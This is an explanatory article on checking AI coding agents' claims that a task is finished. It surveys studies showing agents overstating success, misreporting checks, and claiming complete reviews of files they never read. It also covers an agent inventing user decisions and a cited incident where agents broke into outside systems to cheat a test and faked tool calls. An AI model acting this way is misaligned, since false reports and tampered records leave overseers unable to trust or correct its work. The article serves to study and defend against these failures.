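# Independent verification of AI coding agents' claims to have finished a task

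## Completion reports, evidence and acceptance

A coding agent is an AI model that edits files, runs commands and carries out software tasks with little or no step-by-step supervision. Examples include Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's Copilot cloud agent. When an agent stops working, it writes a message about what it did, often including a line such as "Done, all tests pass". Someone then has to decide whether to use the code. Independent verification means basing that decision on evidence that does not come from the agent.

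Often nobody decides whether to accept the work. According to *Bounded Loops* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026), the dominant agent frameworks treat the agent's message that it has finished as the outcome, so the coordinating software marks the step complete and starts the next one.

### From request to report

An agent works in a loop. A program around the model, called the harness, sends it the user's request. The model replies with either text or a tool call, an instruction to, for example, read a file or run a command. The harness carries out the tool call, adds the output to the conversation and queries the model again. This repeats until the model writes a message to the user instead of calling a tool (Bolin, *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, 2026).

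In an example session from Anthropic's developer documentation, the user asks the agent to fix the failing tests in auth.ts. The agent runs the tests, and three fail. It reads the file and its tests, edits the file and runs the tests again, and all three pass. It then writes, "Fixed the auth bug, all three tests pass now."

In that example the sentence is true, but nothing in the loop checks it. The loop ends because the model produced text with no tool call. The harness attaches a status to the result, but the status only distinguishes a loop that ended normally from one that crashed or hit a limit on turns or spending. According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, an ordinary session stops when Claude judges that it has completed the task or needs more context.

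The agent's final message is the work report, its own account of what it did, checked and achieved. A completion claim is a statement in the report that the task is done, or that the code works or passes its tests. The trajectory is the recorded sequence of the agent's messages, commands and tool outputs. Claude Code writes all of these to a plain text file on the user's computer, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The agent hands over its code as a commit, a saved version of the project's files with its own identifier. This version is called the delivered commit.

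An agent's completion report can conflict with the evidence. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a session in which a user asked an agent to repair a database with missing tables. The agent added calls to a routine for creating the tables and reported that the tables would now exist. It had made the edit, but the routine discarded every command it received because each one began with a comment, and the user got the same errors after restarting the server.

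A report can also be wrong when the work itself is correct. In another of their cases, the agent correctly created four to-do files but reported that the total had risen from six to fourteen, when it had risen to ten.

### How code gets accepted

A unit test is a small program that runs one piece of the code on a known input and compares the result with an expected one. Microsoft's *What is continuous integration?* defines continuous integration as automatically building and testing code every time a team member commits a change. The builds and tests usually run on a separate server. According to GitHub's *Continuous integration*, the results then appear next to the proposed change.

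A pull request proposes moving changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same project) into another. According to GitHub's *Pull requests*, reviewers can see its description, commits, test results and changed lines. Merging the pull request puts the changes into the target branch, which is often the main version that everyone else builds on.

Agents fit into this process much as human programmers do. GitHub's *Overview of Copilot cloud agent* describes an agent that gets its own temporary environment, runs tests there, commits to a branch and can open a pull request. Acceptance is the decision to merge, deploy or build on the agent's work. A person, a program or another agent can make that decision.

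### Verification and validation

Software engineers distinguish between two checks an accepter might want. Verification establishes whether the work meets its specification, and validation establishes whether it meets the need that the specification was supposed to serve. NASA's *IV&V Overview* phrases these as "Are we building the product right?" and "Are we building the right product?", wording that GlobalSpec's *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* traces to the software engineer Barry Boehm in 1984. The current standard, IEEE 1012-2024 (IEEE, 2025), makes the same distinction between conforming to requirements and satisfying the intended use and the users' needs.

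Independent verification and validation (IV&V) gives both jobs to an organisation separate from the developer, with its own expertise, management and budget.

### Four questions behind "tests pass"

Someone who accepts code because an agent reports that all tests pass is assuming that the tests ran, that they ran on the delivered code, that they cover the request, and that the request is right. Any one of these assumptions can be wrong even if the other three are correct.

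Suppose a shop owner asks an agent to make the checkout charge 5% tax on books and 20% on everything else. The tax should then be $0.50 on a $10 book and $4.00 on a $20 lamp. The agent edits the code and reports, "Done. Books now use the reduced rate, and all tests pass."

An agent may report that a task is finished when the relevant tests never ran. Suppose it sets a shop's sales tax rate to 0.5 instead of 0.05, so the shop charges $5.00 of tax on a $10 book. The project has a test that would catch this, but the agent either never ran it or ran a command that looked in the wrong folder, found no tests and finished without an error.

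Comparing an agent's report with its trajectory exposes the simplest false claims about testing. *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (2026) counts runs in which the agent claims passing tests but its command log contains no test run. A test command run on an empty folder is harder to spot, because the log does contain a command. Bhardwaj and colleagues call a check vacuous if it passes when the thing it should examine is missing. An agent could pass such a check by deleting the file. They found 47 vacuous checks in their own catalogue of agent tasks, in code that had shipped and passed review. One was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it let one through because its search pattern was built from its list of genuine citations and didn't match unfamiliar forms.

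A check can also run without anyone learning its result. In a case from Yang and colleagues, an agent filtered the output of a linter, a program that looks for style errors and likely mistakes, down to the line "Checked 236 files in 144ms. No fixes applied." The agent reported "All clean", although the line showed only that the linter had run, not whether it had found errors. A later check found a formatting error.

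**Did the tests run on the delivered code?** This time the agent enters the tax rate correctly as 0.05, runs the tests and sees them pass. It then moves the tax rates into a settings file, mistypes 0.05 as 0.5, and commits without rerunning the tests, so the tests passed on a version that was not delivered.

*AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, includes a very similar case. GPT-5.6 Sol reported that its final program produced the required output for both development cases, but the file it delivered differed from every version it had run. The mismatch can also arise after the commit. Yang and colleagues describe an agent that pushed a fix and reported production "deployed and healthy". The health result was real but came from an older commit, and the new version had not started. In another session, 225 tests passed and the agent reported "Done", but it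 had pushed the work to a different branch from the one the pull request tracked.

Because of this kind of problem, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) sets the rule that a pass for one version never counts as a pass for another, however small the difference.

**Do the tests cover the request?** The tests now run on the delivered commit and pass. One orders a single book and another orders a single lamp, so neither catches that the code applies the first item's tax rate to the whole order. A customer who buys the book and the lamp together should pay $4.50 in tax. If the book comes first, the shop charges 5% of $30, or $1.50.

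The oracle is whatever decides that $4.50 is the correct answer. It might be an expected value in a test, a reference program, or an accountant. The tests here have correct expected values for the baskets they try, but nobody wrote one for a mixed basket. Yang and colleagues found the same gap in real work. An agent tested a rebuilt plugin with a mock client, a stand-in for the real service, and the plugin initialised in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the plugin should start normally. The plugin hung on the user's next attempt because the test had never used the real service.

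**Is the request itself right?** Finally, suppose the code does exactly what the owner asked, including for mixed baskets, and thorough tests run on the delivered commit. However, the owner has misremembered the law, and the reduced rate on books is actually 8%. The shop charges $0.50 in tax where it owes $0.80. Every test still passes because whoever wrote the tests took the expected values from the request.

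Of the four failures, only this one is a validation failure. The 2004 edition of IEEE's standard *Software Verification and Validation* gives correctly implementing business rules as an example of solving the right problem. Neither re-running the tests nor comparing the code with the request would reveal the mistake, so someone has to compare the request with the law.

Keeping the questions apart is practical because they need different checkers. A machine can check whether the tests ran, and on which commit, without understanding tax. Judging coverage requires a person or model that can read the request and think of a mixed basket. Judging the request itself requires knowledge from outside the project. In practice, the last two are hard to separate because real requests leave things out. If the owner had also meant gift cards to be tax-free but never mentioned them, people could reasonably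 disagree about whether the tests or the request fell short.

### Two ways to get acceptance wrong

Any acceptance check can accept wrong work or reject correct work. Factories have long had names for these errors in inspections that test a sample from a batch of goods. NIST's *What kinds of Lot Acceptance Sampling Plans (LASPs) are there?* calls the chance of rejecting an acceptable batch the producer's risk and the chance of accepting an unacceptable one the consumer's risk, each named after the party harmed by the error.

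For agent-written code the corresponding measures are the catch rate, which is the share of wrong submissions that a check rejects, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of correct submissions that it rejects. Neither means much without the other. A check that rejects everything has a perfect catch rate, and one that accepts everything never rejects correct work. (Readers who follow up the sources should watch the symbols. NIST writes α for the risk of rejecting good work, while Bhardwaj and colleagues write α for the rate of accepting bad work.)

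The two rates still do not give the quality of what gets through, because that also depends on how much of the incoming work is wrong. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent submits 100 pieces of work as complete and 30 are wrong. A check with an 80% catch rate rejects 24 of those and lets 6 through. With a 10% false rejection rate it also rejects 7 of the 70 correct pieces. The team ends up with 69 accepted pieces, of which 6, or about 9%, are wrong. In general, if a share p of submissions is wrong, the catch rate is c and the false rejection rate is f, then the wrong share of accepted work is

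p(1 − c) / (p(1 − c) + (1 − p)(1 − f)).

Those 6 pieces are wrong work that the agent submitted as complete, and they are silent misses if nothing else flags them. The 7 false rejections are at least visible, but someone has to spend time finding out that nothing was wrong.

Strict checks cause false rejections when they require one particular solution. A test for a tax program might require a function with a certain name, and so fail a correct program that uses another name. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for repairing security flaws, found that some of its checks assumed the structure of the reference fix, and replaced them with checks of behaviour. It also added tests to catch incomplete repairs, to reduce false acceptances.

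Checks can often accept wrong work or reject correct work. *Veritas* (2026) presents a system that automatically writes checks for agent tasks. It reports that these checks rejected 97% of submissions that changed nothing and 89% of cut or corrupted versions of a reference solution, but also 55% of the intact reference solutions. When the official tests were wrong, it was mostly because they accepted wrong work.

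The 97% and the 89% also show that a catch rate depends on the kind of faulty work being checked. After repairs, Bhardwaj and colleagues' own checks accepted none of 209 deliberately damaged pieces of work. When the researchers froze the checks and damaged the work in new ways, the checks accepted 23.3% of it.

### Why the author's word is weak evidence

An agent's completion claim can be wrong even if the agent is not being deceptive. Jarmak points out that an agent generates its report from its context, the text currently in the model's input, rather than by rechecking the files. The context usually matches the files, but in long sessions the harness replaces older parts of the conversation with a summary, so the model may describe tests it ran hours ago based on only a sentence or two about them.

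Jarmak retells a practitioner's story of an extreme case, in which an agent resumed a task that an earlier attempt had left unfinished. The agent found a nearly finished checklist and a clean working directory, ticked off the remaining steps and declared the task complete. Its claim was consistent with everything in its context but false, because neither attempt had changed the code. The story is an anecdote, but the same error could occur whenever an agent relies on a checklist that doesn't match the code.

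Asking the agent to check its work again is of limited help. If it understood "5% on books" to mean 5% on any order containing a book, it will write the code that way, write a test that expects the same wrong total, and find that the two match. Jarmak argues that a second pass by the same agent keeps many of the same blind spots. Even a strict check has this weakness if it takes its inputs from the agent. Bhardwaj and colleagues call this self-attestation and recommend consulting a value that the agent cannot control.

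An agent's claim to have finished a task is evidence only to the extent that the agent makes it more often when the work is right than when it is wrong. Jarmak reports one model that submitted work in all of its trials and solved the task in 44% of them, so a submission from that model doesn't change the 44% chance that the work is right. Most agents' claims are more informative than that, but Yang and colleagues still found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the 435 work reports they sampled.

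Admissions of failure deserve more trust than claims of completion. *AgentSWE* found that records contradicted nine reports on building and improving agents, all of which claimed completion. It found no contradictions in the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure.

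## How often agents' completion reports are wrong, and how

The 37% figure comes from SWE-chat, a public collection of real sessions between developers and coding agents. The developers had switched on a logging tool and published the logs alongside their code. To find out what kinds of mistake occur, Yang and colleagues classified claims that agents had already admitted were wrong, and they checked a random sample of reports to estimate how common the mistakes are.

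### What agents get wrong

Yang and colleagues started from 1,221 passages that Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had labelled as inaccurate self-reporting in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. To find claims that were clearly in dispute, they kept only those that the user challenged and where the agent then admitted or corrected the error. This left 395 claims, and they classified the 339 with enough evidence in the logs into eleven subtypes.

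| Category | Subtype | Claims | What the agent gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated success (235 claims, 69.3%) | Completeness | 110 | Says everything is done when a required part is missing |
| | Conditions | 71 | Promises behaviour in a situation the code does not handle |
| | Intermediate results | 56 | Treats an edit or a limited check as proof that a feature works |
| Misreported observations (45 claims, 13.3%) | Check results | 21 | Gives a verdict that the check's output does not support |
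| | Actions | 13 | Misstates what it did, or when |
| | Quantities | 11 | Gives a wrong number, or misreads one |
| Faulty explanations (42 claims, 12.4%) | Causes | 25 | Presents a guess about a cause as established |
| | Technical rules | 17 | States a false rule about how a tool or program behaves |
| Misattributed evidence (28 claims, 8.3%) | Object | 13 | Credits work on one feature or service to another |
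| | Version | 12 | Credits work or results from one version to another |
| | Source | 3 | Names the wrong origin for a piece of information |

Some claims have more than one label, so the counts add up to more than 339.

Two cases illustrate overstated success. In the first, a user wanted a web page to offer domains in a dropdown menu. The agent updated one form, the project built without errors, and the agent reported "All changes are in place". But the page's separate controls for adding and editing entries still used text boxes. In the second, an agent raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see all the serious findings. But the search page set a limit of 100 in every request, so the new default never applied.

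Agents rarely seem to invent work outright. Only 13 claims misstated the agent's actions, and in most of the cases Yang and colleagues describe, the agent did real work and then overstated what it achieved. A check that only confirms the agent ran its commands would therefore miss most of these errors.

The percentages cover only errors that a user noticed and the agent acknowledged. People are more likely to notice a feature that doesn't work than a wrong number in a summary, so overstated success may make up a smaller share of all false claims than of the errors counted here.

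### A push to the wrong repository

One agent's report of "Done" after 225 passing tests shows that passing tests are weak evidence that an agent has finished. The agent had to update an outside contributor's pull request, which tracked a branch in the contributor's fork (a separate copy of the project under another account).

The agent merged the changes but pushed them to a new branch in the main repository, so the contributor's fork didn't change. The user noticed because the pull request still showed conflicts with the main version.

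The agent then checked which branch the pull request tracked and pushed to a branch of that name. The pull request still didn't change, because this push also went to the main repository. Eventually the agent worked out that the merge had to go to the fork, so it connected to the fork and pushed there. A final check showed that the pull request pointed to the right commit and had no conflicts.

The tests were sound and, as far as the log shows, so was the code. No test of the code could have revealed the problem, but comparing the commit on the pull request with the commit the agent had tested would have.

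Across 286 cases, the agent spent a mean of 12.71 minutes responding and running tools to sort out a disputed claim. The median was 5.57 minutes, and one case in ten took more than about 32 minutes. These figures leave out the time between the agent's output and the user's next message, so they do not measure the user's own work, which could have taken much more or less time. Users sent an average of 4.3 further messages per case, and 40% of the messages in these cases expressed dissatisfaction, compared with 18% in a sample from other sessions.

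### How many reports contain a false claim

For the random sample, Yang and colleagues drew 500 sessions and took one report from each where they could. They excluded reports that were out of scope or impossible to settle, which left 435. One author compared each report with the earlier conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it went beyond what the records established, but not merely because there was no test.

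By this standard, 162 reports (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of these, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The share of individual claims that were unfaithful is lower. Yang and colleagues do not state it, but they published accuracy figures for a tool they built to detect such claims. Those figures imply that about 484 of the 2,356 claims used to test the tool, or 21%, were unfaithful. The test claims came from 409 reports, at nearly six per report. If unfaithful claims were spread evenly and independently, up to 73% of reports would contain at least one. The actual share is about half that, so unfaithful claims cluster in certain reports, and finding one is good reason to distrust the rest of the report.

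The errors behind the 37% figure vary widely in importance. In one of the sampled reports, the agent said that a list had "infinite scroll" when the page had a "Load more" button. That error is minor, but a false statement that a fix is in production could cause an outage. The figure may also be too low, because the logs did not always show whether a claim was true, and the authors may have missed some claims. They present the figure as a description of their sample, not an estimate for all coding sessions. SWE-chat covers early adopters working in public repositories, so results may differ for company codebases.

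### Reviews that skip files

Real sessions differ, so it is hard to tell from logs whether a false report is due to the agent or the task. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models the same five jobs from the OverclaimBench benchmark. Each job was to review a folder of files. The agents had to plan work from a software team's backlog, vet a collection of mathematical proofs, audit a billing service for security problems, review an infrastructure configuration, and decide whether a payments service was ready to ship.

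Eight proprietary models ran in their vendors' command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Each model attempted each job 20 times, except that Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three code reviews. This left 1,140 runs.

The researchers used the record of tool outputs to determine which files each agent had read. They counted a file as read if even one line unique to it appeared in the agent's context. Even by this lenient measure, the agent left at least one required file entirely unread in 774 runs (67.9%).

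An AI judge then compared the agent's final message and saved report with the list of unread files. In 409 of the 774 incomplete reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete. In another 213, it did not mention the gap, although the prompt had asked it to say how it had scoped its review. In total, 622 reports (80.4%) were misleading. In the other 152, the agent admitted that it had not covered everything.

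The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Counting only explicit false claims would change the ranking. Grok-4.6 had the lowest rate of these, falsely claiming a complete review in 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, but in another 54 it didn't mention that the review was incomplete.

The researchers had planted between one and four defects in each folder to test whether the unread files mattered. Agents that read every file missed 32.4% of the defects. Agents that skipped files without mentioning it missed 42.0%, and those that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2%, about 1.8 times the rate of agents that read everything.

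Agents miss defects because they don't read enough of the code, not because they falsely claim a complete review. They reported 83.2% of defects when they had read all the relevant lines and 1.8% when they had not. The agents that admitted to an incomplete review missed the largest share of defects, 76.8%, but their users knew that someone still had to look at the remaining files.

In a further 1,200 runs with six models, Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited the use of subagents, which are extra agents that the main agent can hand work to. Requiring subagents raised the share of reviews that covered every file, but it did not make the reports more honest. When a review with subagents was still incomplete, the report was misleading in 83% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

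The 67.9% figure should not be applied to coding tasks in general. The researchers made the folders large and scattered the evidence across files, partly because simpler folders did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the jobs mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

### What developers complain about

Tang and colleagues took their evidence from developers' objections. They combined SWE-chat with a second set of published chat logs, giving 20,574 sessions from 1,639 repositories. An AI model picked out each episode in which a developer corrected the agent or pushed back, and a second pass removed episodes that the conversation did not support, leaving 16,118. Two human reviewers checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

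Inaccurate self-reporting appeared in 22.58% of the episodes. It was the third most common complaint, after breaking an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misreading what the developer wanted (26.95%). An episode could have several labels. In more than a quarter of the episodes with inaccurate self-reporting, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, for instance by claiming to have met a condition it hadn't.

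The 22.58% figure corresponds to about 3,640 episodes, so the researchers recorded false reports in at most 18% of sessions, not 22.58%. The true number of false reports could be higher, because developers don't complain about false claims they never notice.

Between February 2025 and April 2026, inaccurate self-reporting made up a growing share of episodes, but the number of episodes per user message fell, so false reports did not necessarily become more frequent. The growth in share is statistically significant in the combined data, but not when Tang and colleagues analyse command-line and code-editor sessions separately. False reports make up a larger share of complaints in command-line sessions (26.66%, against 20.36% in code-editor sessions), and command-line sessions became more common over the period, which may explain part of the trend.

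Serious misrepresentation is much rarer. About 1.8% of 8,600 sessions, drawn from SWE-chat and from one research group's internal use of coding agents, contained a severe case of an agent overselling its success. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as unreviewed code reaching production. An AI judge classified the sessions, and a second model challenged every case the judge rated severe.

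In one severe case, an agent had to interview a user about a planned feature, but the question tool was broken and returned sixteen empty answers. The agent recorded a specific choice for each and committed the list as the user's decisions. In another case, which was not severe, an agent listed a new menu link as verified, although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen it. Yang and colleagues' definition of an unfaithful claim could cover both cases, which explains much of the gap between 2% and 37%.

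### When the task itself has failed

With a benchmark, researchers can compare an agent's claim with the actual outcome, which they often cannot do with logs. In *AgentSWE*, where coding agents build other agents, the builders' own records contradicted 9 of 61 reports (15%). These were 6 of the 42 reports on creating an agent and 3 of the 19 on improving one.

This rate is fairly low, but that does not mean the work was good. In eleven runs the builder finished with a score of at least 90 out of 100 on the example cases it could see, but the agents it delivered averaged 9.9 on hidden cases. An accurate report that the visible cases passed would have been nearly useless for judging those agents. The delivered agents also misreported their own work. Of 33 delivered agents that extended an existing product, 13 reported outcomes that their own logs or saved data contradicted. One was supposed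 to produce five kinds of documentation output, but it left four empty on every hidden case and still declared its run complete.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) examines "false success", in which an agent says it has completed a task but the state of the system shows otherwise. For example, an agent might tell a customer that it has processed a refund when the database contains no refund. The main data come from tau2-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service tasks such as changing flights and issuing refunds.

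The agents failed 1,730 of 9,876 runs, and 616 of those failures were false successes. That is 35.6% of failures but only 6.2% of all runs. The share of failures that were false successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview.

The type of task mattered even more. False successes made up 45% to 48% of failures in the airline and retail tasks but only 3% in the telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could independently inspect the state of the system, for instance by checking whether their phone worked. This may be because an independent check discourages false claims or exposes them before the conversation ends. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only one of the three domains that worked this way and it produced just 15 false successes.

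He also examined AppWorld, in which agents write code to carry out tasks in simulated email, payment and music apps and then record either success or failure. Agents recorded success in 75.8% of the failed runs for which they recorded a status. This figure excludes two agent designs that always recorded success. The models are also old, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.

### Why the rates differ so much

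The same set of runs can produce very different rates of false claims, depending on whether they are counted against all attempts, claims of completion or failures. *RUIBench* (Bai, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) had Claude Code and Codex control simulated robots and compared their claims of completion with the physical result. The data are unusually complete, though the tasks were not software tasks. Per 1,000 attempts, Claude Code claimed completion 946 times, and 246 of those claims were false. It failed about 300 times in total. So 25% of its attempts ended in a false claim, 26% of its claims were false, and 82% of its failures ended in a false claim.

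All three percentages are correct, but they measure different things. The 82% shows how rarely the agent admits failure. The 26% shows how often someone who relies on a claim will be wrong.

| Source | What counts as a false report | Out of | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Overstated success | 339 claims already admitted to be wrong | 69% |
| Yang and colleagues | An unfaithful claim | 2,356 claims in sampled reports | 21% (implied) |
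| Yang and colleagues | At least one unfaithful claim | 435 sampled reports | 37% |
| Smyth and colleagues | A gap in the review denied or left unmentioned | 774 incomplete reviews | 80% |
| Smyth and colleagues | The same | All 1,140 reviews | 55% |
| Tang and colleagues | Misreported work that a developer objected to | 16,118 objections of all kinds | 23% |
| Sessions from SWE-chat and internal use | A severe case of overselling | 8,600 sessions | 2% |
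| *AgentSWE* | Completion claimed against the agent's own records | 61 final reports | 15% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | Success claimed after failure | 1,730 failed runs | 36% |
| Advani, tau2-bench | The same | All 9,876 runs | 6% |
| Advani, AppWorld | Success recorded after failure | 1,879 failed runs with a recorded status | 76% |
| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | A false claim of completion | All completion claims | 26% |
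| Bai and colleagues, Claude Code | The same | All failed attempts | 82% |

The method researchers use to find errors also affects which errors they count. Tang and colleagues could count a false report only if a developer objected in the chat, whereas Yang and colleagues read a sample of reports, whether or not anyone had questioned them. The second method catches errors that users overlook, but also errors that users would not care about.

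The three studies of real sessions are not fully independent, because all of them draw on SWE-chat, and Yang and colleagues took their disputed claims from Tang and colleagues' labels. If developers who publish their logs use agents differently from other developers, all three sets of results will reflect that.

Someone deciding whether to accept code needs to know the share of submissions that are wrong, which is p in the formula for the quality of accepted work. None of these studies measures p directly for everyday coding. The 37% figure comes from the closest setting, but it counts faulty reports, which can accompany correct code, and it misses wrong code whose report is accurate. A team would do better to estimate p from its own past submissions than to use a number from the table.

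### What causes false reports

Researchers have proposed several causes. The evidence for them is uneven, and more than one could apply to the same report.

The most commonly suggested explanation for wrong completion reports is that training rewards agents for appearing to finish. Developers train AI models with reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts. If the grader cannot tell completed work from a convincing claim of completion, the model can earn the same score for either. Smyth and colleagues also suggest that training tasks may be too easy. If the model always does the work it reports in training, it never learns to distinguish doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the problem appears only on longer or more tedious jobs.

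The best evidence that training rewards contribute to false reports is OpenAI's account of its o3 model. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding the model for admitting failure. Yet the three GPT-5.6 models in OverclaimBench, which OpenAI released after that change, still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The rest of their training may still favour apparent success, or there may also be another cause. Tang and colleagues offer the reward explanation for the trends they found too, but neither group varied the rewards to test it.

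One of Advani's results fits this explanation less well. If agents claim success because real success takes a lot of effort, false claims should be most common on hard tasks. In AppWorld, however, false successes made up 88% of failures at the easiest level and 70% at the hardest. The explanation could still be right, because agents may fail hard tasks more often, and false successes per attempt could then rise even as their share of failures falls.

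Another proposed cause is that an agent's own tests repeat its misreading of the request, as in the example of the tax on books. Tang and colleagues found misreadings in 27% of contested episodes. In one, an agent built infinite scrolling when the developer wanted numbered pages. But none of these studies measured how often an agent's own tests repeat its misreading.

The closest evidence is an example from Yang and colleagues in which tests passed but missed a case. An agent had to make sure that several kinds of database table had the same indexes, which are structures that speed up searches. Two tests passed and the agent reported "All tasks complete". However, the code stopped early if a table already had a certain kind of key, so it never added the missing indexes. The tests did not include such a table. It is unclear whether the agent misunderstood the requirement or overlooked the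 case.

*AgentSWE* reports a small experiment in which a builder was told to write extra test cases of its own and run its program from end to end. On a task to translate scientific PDFs, the mean score on hidden cases rose from 39 to 49, which is within the normal variation between runs. On a task to produce slides, it rose from 30 to 31. Each condition had only three runs, and the experiment measured the quality of the work, not the accuracy of the reports. Still, the results give little reason to expect that more self-testing will solve the problem.

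Lost context is a third possible cause, since an agent may forget an earlier instruction or report on work it can no longer see in full. Tang and colleagues identified context loss as a cause in only 4.30% of all contested episodes. That may be an underestimate for false reports, since they could not determine the cause in 48% of the self-reporting cases. In OverclaimBench, all the files for each job fitted within every model's context window, yet most reports on incomplete reviews were still misleading. Agents can therefore make false claims without running out of context, although running out could make false claims more frequent in long sessions.

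The error with the most direct evidence is that agents infer too much from partial checks. In 56 of the 339 claims that Yang and colleagues classified, the agent treated an edit or an intermediate result as proof that a feature worked. Tang and colleagues describe the same pattern, in which agents report partial or unverified work as complete. In a typical false success in AppWorld, the agent read a lot of data, changed nothing and reported success.

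Agents could often have avoided the error by looking again. In an analysis of 23 of the robot tasks, Bai and colleagues found that Claude Code made 70% of its false claims, and Codex 92%, without taking another observation. A fresh AI judge recognised 70% of Claude Code's failures and 81% of Codex's from the last images the agent had received. The judge for Codex used the same underlying model as Codex, so the model could recognise failures that it had missed at the end of its own attempts.

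Agents arrive at false claims by checking their work only partially, and they may stop checking because training rewards them for finishing. More reasoning does not reliably help. Qwen3-Max-Thinking-Preview, which had the highest rate of false success in Advani's tau2-bench data, often reasoned that an action should have worked instead of checking whether it had.

### Error and deception

All three studies classify claims without judging the agent's intent, so their rates don't measure how often agents lie. Yang and colleagues count a claim as unfaithful if the records contradict it or fail to support it, whatever the agent's reasons. Smyth and colleagues define overclaiming without reference to intent, and Advani compares only the claim and the outcome. An agent that misreads a log would count the same as one that knowingly invents a result.

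Showing intent would require other evidence, such as reasoning in which the agent notes that a test failed before it reports a pass. The 2% of sessions with severe overselling include cases of this kind, but that figure is not a rate of deception either, because a case could also qualify for its consequences alone or because the agent had no basis for what it said. The agent that invented sixteen user decisions qualified for the second reason. Its reasoning presented each choice as the user's, so the log contains no sign that the agent knew the record was false.

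Some agents have tampered with evidence on purpose. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI models, into an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into systems at the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected the scorer to read their trajectories and tested ways to alter them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts showed clear evidence of faked tool calls.

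Whether an agent meant to deceive affects which evidence a reviewer can use to check its claim. After an honest mistake, the trajectory still shows what happened, so the reviewer can find the error by reading it. If the agent is willing and able to fake tool calls, the reviewer needs records that the agent could not have written.

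## What makes a verifier independent

Records that the agent could not have written are of limited use if the agent decides which ones the reviewer sees or how long the review lasts. Software engineers already faced this problem with human developers. In the 2004 edition of its verification standard, IEEE (2005) defines independent verification and validation (IV&V) by technical, managerial and financial independence. Each takes a different kind of control away from the developer.

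### The three parameters

Technical independence means that the verifiers did not work on the software and that they form their own understanding of the problem. It is meant to catch subtle errors that people close to the solution overlook. In the shop example, a verifier who starts from the owner's request might notice that the book rate should not apply to the whole order.

Verifiers also need their own test and analysis tools, because a fault in a tool they share with the developers can hide faults in the software. IEEE allows them to share compilers, and simulators that would cost too much to duplicate, but expects them to test shared tools first. It doesn't require this testing for off-the-shelf tools with a long history of use, where the main thing to check is the input data.

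Managerial independence means that a separate organisation runs the verification. That organisation decides which parts of the software to examine, how and when to examine them, and which problems to pursue. It reports its findings to the developers and the programme's managers at the same time, without needing the developers' approval. This stops developers from steering verifiers away from weak code or withholding unfavourable findings.

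Verifiers can lose this freedom without anyone meaning to interfere. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software*, NASA never gave its own IV&V Facility a complete list of software projects, so the facility couldn't identify every project that needed an assessment.

Financial independence means that someone other than the developer controls the verification budget. Otherwise the developer can divert the money when a project runs late, forcing the verifiers to stop before they finish. An outsider may then be unable to tell whether the check found no problems or ended early.

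Arthur and Nance (2000), in *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, repeat an earlier author's question about whether a meat inspector should work for the packing house. They argue that a company's quality assurance team is in the same position, because it ultimately reports to the same manager as the developers, and that manager also wants the product out on time. Florence (2012), in *Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V)*, adds that quality assurance checks whether people followed the standards and plans, and typically does not judge whether the product is technically adequate. A program that confirms only that a coding agent ran the required commands is doing this kind of quality assurance.

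IEEE has replaced the 2004 edition several times, most recently with IEEE 1012-2024, but the three parameters have long been stable. The 1998 edition, which Arthur and Nance quote, has almost the same text, except that it uses "must" instead of "should" in requiring verifiers to form their own understanding of the problem. *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, from the Malaysian government's Jabatan Digital Negara, cites the 2012 edition for all three parameters, and NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (2022) still defines IV&V by them. A team that has to comply with the standard should use the 2024 text, since small changes like "must" to "should" can matter.

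### What weaker forms give up

Many projects settle for less than full independence. IEEE describes five common arrangements and grades each one.

| Form | Who does the checking | Technical | Managerial | Financial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | An organisation separate from the developer | Rigorous | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Modified | A separate organisation that reports to whoever manages the whole development | Rigorous | Conditional | Rigorous |
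| Integrated | A separate organisation that works side by side with the developers | Conditional | Rigorous | Rigorous |
| Internal | The developer's own staff, preferably not those who built the software | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional |
| Embedded | The developer's own staff, working alongside the development team | Minimal | Minimal | Minimal |

In classical IV&V, the developer and the verifier can belong to the same organization. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, a chapter of a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, gives the example of the US Navy's Trident submarines, for which one Navy laboratory wrote the software and another verified it.

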